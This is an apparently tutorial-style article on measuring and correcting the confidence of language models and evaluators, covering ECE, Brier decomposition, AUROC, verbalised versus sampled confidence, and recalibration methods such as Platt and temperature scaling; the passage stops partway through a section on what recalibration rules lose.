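# Calibrating the confidence of AI systems and the judgements of evaluators without losing useful signal

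## Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence calibration means comparing how sure a system or person claims to be with how often they are right, and correcting any mismatch. It matters for language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. With reliable confidence scores, users could pass doubtful answers to an expert or try a stronger model. The people and programs that grade answers can also need calibration, because they can be too generous or too harsh. But correcting confidence scores or grades can make them right on average while shrinking the differences between the scores of good and bad answers, which are what most users want the scores for.

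Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that a system or person attaches to an answer or verdict as its probability of being right. Calibration is agreement between that number and the proportion of such answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Calibration is perfect when this agreement holds at every level, so that P(correct | confidence = p) = p for all p. Discrimination is how far right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Usage varies. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses "calibration" for the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which is discrimination as defined here.

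Accuracy, calibration and discrimination can each change while the other two stay put. Take four imaginary systems that answer the same 100 questions.

| System | Confidence | Right answers | Calibrated | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all 100 | 60 | yes | no |
| B | 0.9 on 50, 0.3 on 50 | 45 of the 50 at 0.9, 15 of the 50 at 0.3 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.99 on 50, 0.9 on 50 | 45 of the 50 at 0.99, 15 of the 50 at 0.9 | no | yes, exactly as B |
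| D | 0.8 on all 100 | 80 | yes | no |

A and B differ only in discrimination, B and C only in calibration, and A and D only in accuracy. Suppose someone has time to check 50 answers by hand. With system A, they can only choose the 50 at random, and will find about 20 of the 40 errors. With system B, they can check the answers rated 0.3 and find 35. System C's numbers are far too high, but checking the lower-rated half finds the same 35 errors. C is also easy to fix by replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.9 with 0.3. No such replacement can help A separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives every answer the same number.

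Real systems can come close to A. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) studied five small models of the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. About 28% of the answers in their main comparison were right. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, the confidence that the models stated in words never rose above 0.50 after recalibration. It stayed near the overall success rate, so its calibration error was low, but it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

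### From rain forecasts to language models

Meteorologists met these problems first. *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* (Wilks) traces the first recognisably modern probability forecasts to a 1920 paper by Cleve Hallenbeck. Trials followed in the 1950s, and the US Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 such forecasts from the experimental period. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters put the chance of rain below 0.2, and 50% of the time when they put it at 0.8 or above. Like system C, the forecasts were overconfident at the top but ranked the days in a sensible order, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. He also warned that close agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show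 how useful the forecasts are, because the most useful ones tend to be near 0 or 1. Guidance from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, published on the World Meteorological Organization's site, still lists reliability (the meteorologists' word for calibration) and discrimination as separate attributes of a forecast.

Guo and colleagues show that neural networks were no longer well calibrated by 2017. They cite a 2005 study that found earlier networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

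Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether the probabilities of the language models T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated on question answering, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, later reported good calibration on multiple-choice questions for Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. This result depended heavily on the format of the questions. The models had to see lettered options, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" damaged both accuracy and calibration. Across BIG-Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

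### Four ways to get a confidence number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it might write next. If the answer to a question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compares the raw probability of the chosen letter with a normalised version, which divides it by the total probability of all the valid letters. Suppose the model chooses B with probability 0.30, the other letters share 0.10, and the remaining 0.60 goes to words such as "The" that might begin a sentence. The raw confidence is then 0.30 and the normalised confidence is 0.75. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the calibration errors of the two versions differed by 0.149 on average, and researchers commonly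 report both versions under the same name.

Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the string grows, and researchers often compensate by averaging the logarithms of those probabilities. But a string is also only one wording of an answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability among them, so each may have a low probability even when the model is confident in the answer. Kadavath and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure called P(True). They show the model a question with a proposed answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and record the probability the model assigns to A.

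Verbalised confidence is the probability a model states in its reply when asked, so measuring it requires no access to the model's internals. The method works with any commercial model and costs almost nothing, which explains its popularity, but the number is itself generated text and depends heavily on how the researcher asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as an integer from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for errors. They had decided beforehand that a correlation of at least 0.60 between formats would count as a stable signal, but they found correlations of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Most of the integers were also useless for sorting answers, since 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher.

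It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after a model works out its answer, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5, and systems B and C above would score 0.81. Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC on mathematics was 0.500 before solving and 0.791 after. A confidence can't always be extracted from a model's reply. On one test, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract one from 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies under one wording of the question, compared with 94% or more under three other wordings.

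To measure sample agreement, a researcher asks the model the same question several times, with random token sampling left on, and counts how often its answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a second model to reduce each reply to a short standard form, then take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven of ten replies amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

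Semantic entropy is a closely related measure. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to a question and put two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. They then compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of a group. In the simplest version, p is the group's share of the answers. Ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. High entropy means low confidence. We can test directly whether entropy discriminates, but because it is not a probability, we can test whether it is calibrated only after converting it to a scale from 0 to 1.

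Agreement between repeated answers does not reveal errors that a model makes consistently. A model that has picked up a common misconception in training may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim their method at what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run would give a different answer.

The remaining source is a classifier on the model's internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A researcher records hidden states for a set of questions, marks which questions the model answered correctly, and fits a second, usually much simpler model that turns a hidden state into a probability of being right. Kadavath and colleagues built a more elaborate version, P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question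 and trained the whole network, with an added output, to predict the share of correct answers before it wrote any. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task, so some of what the classifier had learned was specific to trivia. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the classifier to predict semantic entropy instead, so it needs no correctness labels and, after training, no repeated sampling.

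Such a classifier may not reveal what the model knows. Ghosh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a model's state just after the prompt, whether its sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions the signal seemed to appear in the earliest layers, but in 9 of 11 cases a plain word-count model of the question did at least as well, so the classifier may have picked up little more than which questions look hard. On the other hand, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a well-calibrated accuracy signal inside models, in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that governs the confidence they state. If that is right, a model that states its confidence poorly may still have a better estimate internally.

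### Does it work to ask?

For a while, the evidence favoured asking models to state their confidence over using their token probabilities. By 2023 most widely used models had been trained on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence these models stated was often better calibrated than their probabilities. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on three sets of factual questions. Using stated confidence reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.078 to 0.024 on trivia, and from 0.445 to 0.350 on questions built around popular misconceptions. On the misconception questions, the error fell to 0.198 when the prompt asked for four guesses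 with a probability for each.

Many of the companies did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by sampling ten answers and counting how often each one appeared. Strictly speaking, verbalised confidence therefore outperformed a form of sample agreement, a detail that later summaries tend to omit.

Better calibration did not always bring a better ranking, either. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, asking the model for its confidence instead of estimating it from repeated samples cut the calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071. But a measure of accuracy among the most confident answers fell from 0.865 to 0.793, so the lower error was little help to a user deciding which answers to trust. Part of that fall may come from the answers themselves, since the sampling method returns the most common of ten answers and the verbal method returns a single answer.

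Karmakar and Chatterjee's 2026 audit suggests the opposite. Its main results on confidence come from five small open models tested on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 23% | 60 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 29% | 61 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 | 16% | 78 points |
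| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 28% | 71 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 26% | 67 points |

These models got most questions wrong, but their average stated confidence was between 83% and 98%. Their normalised token probabilities on the same questions were 25 to 60 points lower, and so closer to their actual accuracy. The gap remained for all five models when the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, although Llama's shrank to 32 points on the only prompt that still gave enough readable replies.

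The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues tested some of the largest models of their day on short factual questions, while the audit tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions that were mostly too hard for them. On the audit's four easier tests, verbalised confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse. The overconfidence also doesn't extend to every large model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and found Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat underconfident in all four categories of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer but smaller model, was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. The quality of verbalised confidence seems to depend on both the model and the kind of question,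 and a figure such as "60 to 78 points" should appear with the names of the models.

### Confidence scores, verdicts and totals

Corrections can apply to evaluators' verdicts and total scores as well as to confidence scores. An evaluator can be a person, a simple program or an automated judge (a language model that grades in place of a person). It gives a verdict on each answer, such as "right", "wrong" or "seven out of ten". Adding up many verdicts gives a total score, such as the percentage of answers marked correct, and published rankings usually show this total.

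People rechecked 200 of the automated verdicts in Ghosh and colleagues' study and agreed with 195. In the other five, the program had marked correct mathematics as wrong because of its formatting, so the accuracy figures for mathematics are slightly too low. The recheck can be used to adjust those figures, but not to identify which of the unchecked answers deserve a better mark.

In a much larger case, Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring program took the first character of a reply as the chosen option. When they told the models to reason before answering, replies began with words like "The" or "Let", and average accuracy on a four-option science test appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Adding about 65 points to every total would have given a believable average but left roughly 1,500 correct answers, out of 2,500 replies, marked wrong. The researchers instead searched each stored reply for its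 final answer, which brought the average to 76% and corrected most of the individual verdicts.

Grading errors also affect how well calibrated confidence scores appear, because measuring calibration requires a person or a system to judge which answers are correct. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to make those judgements.

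## Measuring calibration and discrimination

Researchers measure confidence with several formulas, and the choice of formula can decide which system looks best. For example, two forecasters might rate the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Forecaster A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, like system A above. Forecaster B gives 0.95 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.45 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. B separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as system B did, but both its confidence levels are too high.

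To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They then average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confₖ − accₖ|

N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, confₖ their average confidence and accₖ the share that are right. All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so A's ECE is 0. B's gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.15, so its ECE is 0.10. A scores better on this measure, although B is more useful to anyone choosing which answers to check by hand.

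The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A is penalised 0.16 for each of its 60 right answers and 0.36 for each of its 40 wrong ones, which gives an average of 0.24. B scores 0.1625, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

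AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. For B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the wrong answer does in 75, and the two tie in 750. Ties count half, so B's AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them:

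Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (confₖ − accₖ)². This is the calibration error, with squared gaps. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − base rate)². This is large when the groups differ widely in accuracy.
- Uncertainty = base rate × (1 − base rate). This depends only on the share of answers that are right, so no forecaster can change it.

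| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | B recalibrated to 0.90 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.1625 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The formula follows from the error within a single group. If every answer in a group has confidence c and a share a of them are right, their average squared error is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). Setting c equal to a removes the first term. The second term remains whatever c is, because the group mixes right and wrong answers. This second term is 0.09 and 0.21 for B's two groups, or 0.15 on average. A puts all 100 answers in one group, where the term is 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is B's resolution, the reduction in error that comes from sorting the answers.

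Replacing B's 0.95 with 0.90 and its 0.45 with 0.30 therefore brings reliability to 0 without changing resolution. Replacing both numbers with 0.6 would also bring B's ECE to 0, but it would turn B into A and raise its Brier score from 0.1625 to 0.24. A reader given only the ECE before and after could not tell which correction was made.

Resolution doesn't show whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If B gave 0.30 to the good half and 0.90 to the bad half, its resolution would still be 0.09. Reliability would rise to 0.36 and the AUROC would fall to 0.19, so it makes sense to read resolution alongside one of these. The identity is exact only if all the answers in a group have the same confidence. With ordinary bins it is an approximation, and the Brier score calculated from published terms often differs from the published score by about a thousandth. *Measures of predictive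 accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) derives the same three-part split for a family of loss functions that includes squared error.

Comparing Brier scores across sets of questions is risky because the uncertainty term depends on the questions. In a rainforest where it rains on 95% of days, a forecast of 0.95 every day shows no skill, yet its Brier score is 0.0475, far better than B's. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) therefore reports the Brier skill score, which is the share of the uncertainty that a forecaster removes: (uncertainty − Brier) / uncertainty. It is 0 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.375 for B after recalibration.

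A model's Brier score can improve while its discrimination gets worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models for the probability of a yes on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.207 on events settled by the end of 2024 and 0.193 on events settled from mid-2025, which were mostly too recent for its training data. Its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, but its score improved because the reliability term fell from 0.023 to 0.012 and because the newer outcomes were less evenly balanced, which cut the uncertainty from 0.233 to 0.215. The skill score works out slightly lower on the newer events, at 0.10 instead of 0.11. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a Brier score of 0.234 on those events, which is worse than the 0.216 that a constant forecast at the base rate would have received.

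### Three faults of ECE

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, so the same forecasts can get different scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a confidence of 0.62 to 50 answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.58 to another 50, of which 30% are right. With ten equal bins, the two groups fall on either side of the boundary at 0.6, and the ECE is 0.28. With three equal bins, both groups fall in the middle bin, their errors cancel, and the ECE is 0.

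ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. If a bin holds ten answers, each with a 0.8 chance of being right, and a forecaster correctly gives each a confidence of 0.8, exactly eight will be right only 30% of the time. The average gap between confidence and observed accuracy is about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for a bin of 1,000 answers. Because ECE ignores the sign of the gap, chance gaps in different bins don't cancel. The same noise inflates resolution, since accuracy varies between bins by chance even when confidence carries no information.

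*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times. With 200 predictions and the usual 15 bins, ECE was regularly large even though the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem for anyone using ECE to show that a correction worked. ECE can also underestimate the error, because opposite errors cancel within a wide bin. The paper also compared which of three correction methods each measure would select for ten real image classifiers. Standard ECE agreed with the researchers' best estimate of the true calibration error on three of the ten.

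Chance variation can inflate estimates of expected calibration error (ECE). One remedy is to put equal numbers of answers in each bin and use as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from one bin to the next. Another is to subtract the amount that chance is expected to add. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes such a correction and warns that the size of the overestimate can differ between models, so even a ranking of models by ECE may be wrong. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often, while corrected estimates can fall slightly below zero.

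In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) measure calibration error without bins. They fit a recalibration function on part of the data and measure how much it improves the forecasts on the rest. If a model is perfectly calibrated, recalibration can't improve its forecasts. A fitted function can never beat the ideal one on average, so the method gives a lower bound on the calibration error, whereas ordinary ECE tends to overestimate it.

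ECE is also not a proper scoring rule, and more data or better bins cannot change that. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper because, if an answer has probability q of being right and the forecaster says c, the expected loss is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when c equals q. ECE does not give forecasters this incentive. Suppose a forecaster knows that half the answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and half have a 0.3 chance. Given enough answers, the forecaster's expected ECE is 0 whether they state those probabilities or say 0.6 for every answer.

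In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2025) tried this trick on a real image classifier. They measured its average accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that number as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. They compared the result with temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all confidences with a single fitted number.

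| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score (over all classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The constant has by far the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Chidambaram and Ge point out that many influential papers, including the 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues, report only accuracy and ECE, and that readers cannot detect a useless constant from those two figures. They recommend always adding a proper score. Besides the Brier score, the usual choice is the logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability given to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does and becomes infinite if p is 0.

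### What AUROC misses

AUROC easily detects a useless constant confidence, but it depends only on the order of the confidences, and people often act on their size. Suppose a user gains one point by acting on a right answer, loses two by acting on a wrong one, and scores nothing by passing. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above two thirds. With forecaster B, the user acts on the 50 answers at 0.95 and gains 45 − 10 = 35 points. System C from the previous section has the same AUROC of 0.81, but it gave 0.99 to the more accurate half and 0.9 to the less accurate half. A user who trusted those numbers would act on all 100 answers and lose 20 points. The user would do better even with forecaster A, passing every time because 0.6 is below the threshold.

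The overall difficulty of the questions also doesn't affect the order. Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that AUROC stays the same when the share of right answers changes, as long as the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers do not. B gives 0.95 to three quarters of the right answers and one eighth of the wrong ones. At those rates, if only 80 of 800 answers to harder questions are right, B gives 0.95 to 60 right answers and 90 wrong ones. The AUROC is still 0.81, but an answer at 0.95 now has a 40% chance of being right.

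Because AUROC does not depend on difficulty, it is useful for comparing signals across tests, but a high AUROC does not show that the confidence scores are accurate enough to act on. AUROC also counts all pairs of correct and incorrect answers equally, including those far from any threshold a user would choose. People who set thresholds therefore often prefer risk–coverage curves, which plot the error rate among accepted answers against the share accepted.

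### An audit of five small models

The audit of Qwen2.5 models by Ghosh and colleagues contains a real counterpart to forecasters A and B. They fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before collecting results. They tested each of the five models on six kinds of task: well-known facts, obscure facts, deliberately difficult factual questions, school arithmetic, and easier and harder mathematics problems. For each of the 30 combinations of model and task, they used 500 questions and kept 100 of them for testing.

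The researchers compared verbalised confidence (from the five-label format, with each label converted to a fixed probability), agreement among ten sampled answers, and a classifier on the model's hidden state before it began to answer. They then recalibrated each source separately for every combination of model and task.

They wrongly predicted that sample agreement would have the lowest ECE and verbalised confidence the highest. Over all the test questions available for each source, the ECEs were 0.043 for sample agreement, 0.037 for the classifier and 0.036 for verbalised confidence, differences small enough to be chance. These figures covered different questions for each source, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 842 questions for which all three sources were available.

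| Source of confidence | ECE (15 bins) | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sample agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalised confidence has the best ECE of the three methods and sample agreement the worst, but their Brier scores rank them in the opposite order. Compared with verbalised confidence, sample agreement is 0.006 worse on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution. Always forecasting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.202. Verbalised confidence lowers this score by 15% and sample agreement lowers it by 28%.

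Sampling noise can't explain the gap in resolution, because with 842 questions in ten bins it adds less than 0.003 on average to either term. But it could account for most of the reliability figures for verbalised confidence and the classifier, so we can't tell which of the two is better calibrated. The comparison also depends on the number of bins, since the classifier's ECE is almost equal to that of verbalised confidence with ten bins but clearly worse with fifteen. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that sample agreement has a higher calibration error because ten samples give a coarse score that is often close to 0 or 1.

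The verbalised row also covers only one of the audit's three ways of asking, and the answers from the three barely correlated and sometimes plainly contradicted each other. Even when a model put its confidence at 90 or more out of 100, it chose to pass 27% of the time if a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. A different format might have produced a different resolution, so we can't tell from the table how much a model can convey in words.

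A fixed cutoff was also misleading. The researchers counted confidence above 0.5 as high and found 86 questions where verbalised confidence was low and sample agreement high, but only 9 of the opposite kind. Recalibrated verbalised confidence almost never rose above 0.5, so the cutoff made it look too low, even though the average difference between the two scores was only −0.006.

All five models are small and from one family, and larger models may be better at putting their confidence into words. The 842 questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations, and each combination had 500 questions instead of the planned 2,000. Sample agreement also takes about ten times as much compute. Sampling's advantage over one verbal format seems solid for these models, but the two-to-one ratio may not hold for others.

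Recalibrating each combination separately also raised the correlation between verbalised confidence and the classifier from 0.09 to 0.83, mostly because both then reflected how hard each task was for each model. Part of the resolution in every row probably comes from the same information, such as the fact that a small model fails at hard mathematics. That part would be there even if the confidence contained nothing about the particular answer.

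### Confidence that ignores the answer

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme case of this possibility. They generated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question had a random difficulty d between 0 and 1, and each of its answers was right with probability 1 − d. They then scored a confidence measure that gave 1 − d to every answer, right or wrong. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, slightly above forecaster B's AUROC.

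A score that rates all answers to a question equally cannot help anyone choose between them. Xia and colleagues call such confidence uninformative in practice, but that seems too strong, because knowing which questions are hard would greatly help someone decide which ones to send to an expert. However, ECE and AUROC computed over many questions cannot show whether a score can do more than separate hard questions from easy ones.

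Xia and colleagues propose measures that use several answers to each question, without labels for which are correct. A language model groups the answers that have the same meaning.

- Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence among answers in the largest group, averaged over questions. It is 1 if a change of wording never changes the confidence.
- Sensitivity compares the largest group with the smallest. It takes the average difference in confidence between answers from the two groups, subtracts the average difference within the largest group, and averages the size of the result over questions.

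Suppose seven of ten answers mean "Paris", two mean "Lyon" and one means "Nice". If every "Paris" answer has confidence 0.8 and the "Nice" answer has 0.3, the question contributes 1 to stability and 0.5 to sensitivity. If all ten answers have confidence 0.8, it contributes 1 to stability and 0 to sensitivity. Robustness, a related measure, tests whether confidence stays the same when the instructions change but the answer does not.

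The researchers applied these measures to ten sources of confidence in 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models of up to 123 billion parameters. The table gives average results for some of these sources on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Sequence likelihood is confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and Platt scaling is a correction that shifts and stretches all the scores by one fitted rule.

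| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK), from the question alone | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

P(IK), the classifier that predicts success before the model has answered, behaves like the simulated score. It has the lowest ECE in the table and an AUROC close to the best, but no sensitivity. Most of the ten sources scored high on stability and low on sensitivity. The study covered only factual questions in English, and it left out sample agreement because the new measures rely on repeated answers.

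Sensitivity can be low because the scores lie close together, even if they depend on the answer. Platt scaling, for example, cut the sensitivity of sequence likelihood from 0.20 to 0.04 while its AUROC stayed at 0.84. The measure also counts any difference in confidence between two answers, even one that favours the wrong answer. In the simulation, random confidences of 0 and 1 had a sensitivity of 0.18, higher than eight of the ten real sources had on PopQA. There is some evidence that the differences are meaningful, since the sensitivity of P(True) was 0.12 higher when exactly one of the two answers was right than when both were right or both were wrong.

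When answers are marked right or wrong, a more direct test is to compute AUROC only among answers to the same question. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* for two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They fitted a classifier to the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, and tested it on four sets of factual questions with ten answers per question. On one set, its ordinary AUROC for Qwen was 0.91. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest classifier score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer, and far worse than a perfect selector would have.

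## Correcting all confidence scores with one rule

A model's overconfidence often follows a regular pattern, so people can correct its confidence scores without examining each new answer. They mark a sample of its answers right or wrong, work out how confidence relates to accuracy, and use that relation to adjust every new score. *Local Calibration* (2021) lists four standard methods of this kind: Platt scaling, temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. It calls them global because each applies one transformation to all cases.

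All four methods need a labelled set that records the confidence of each prediction and whether it was right. Guo and colleagues also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### The four methods

Platt scaling and temperature scaling use log-odds. The log-odds of a confidence c are z = ln(c / (1 − c)), which is 0 at a confidence of 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and −2.2 at 0.1. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by John Platt, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another:

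new confidence = σ(a × z + b)

A program searches for the values of a and b that give the lowest average logarithmic score on the labelled set. Changing a stretches or squeezes the confidences, and changing b shifts them all up or down. If a neural network supplies a logit, which is its raw output before conversion to a probability, that logit replaces z.

Temperature scaling drops the shift and keeps the squeeze:

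new confidence = σ(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 moves confidences towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them away, but a confidence of exactly 0.5 stays the same. When a model chooses among several options, the program divides each option's logit by T, takes exponentials and rescales them to sum to 1. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) points out that raising each final probability to the power 1/T and rescaling is the same operation, so someone who has only the probabilities can still apply the correction.

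Isotonic regression finds the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error on the labelled set, without assuming a particular curve. A program sorts the labelled answers by confidence. Wherever a group is less accurate than the group just below it, the program merges the two and gives both their joint accuracy, repeating this until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) names this method and Platt scaling as the two most popular corrections of the time.

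Histogram binning is the crudest of the four. It divides the confidence scale into bins of equal width or with equal numbers of answers. It then replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of that bin's labelled answers that were correct, so a higher bin can receive a lower number than the bin below it.

The table shows how each method affects the confidence scores of forecaster B from the previous section, who was right on 90% of the answers given 0.95 and 30% of the answers given 0.45.

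| Method | Fitted on the labelled set | 0.95 becomes | 0.45 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | a = 0.97, b = −0.65 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Temperature scaling | T = 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Isotonic regression | two steps | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Histogram binning (ten bins) | accuracy in each bin | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Temperature scaling does worst here because B is too confident at both levels. The upper number has to move towards 0.5 and the lower one away from it, and a single T can't do both. The documentation for the Python library scikit-learn (in a copy on GitVerse) similarly advises that Platt scaling may be the better choice for very badly calibrated classifiers on very unbalanced data, because it has the extra shift.

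### What a rule can keep or lose

A rule that takes in only the confidence has to treat two answers with the same confidence alike, so it can never separate them. It can only keep groups of answers apart or merge them. A merged group has the average accuracy of its parts, which lowers resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards sorting. Suppose two groups make up shares w₁ and w₂ of all answers and have accuracies a₁ and a₂. Merging them costs

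loss of resolution = w₁ × w₂ / (w₁ + w₂) × (a₁ − a₂)²

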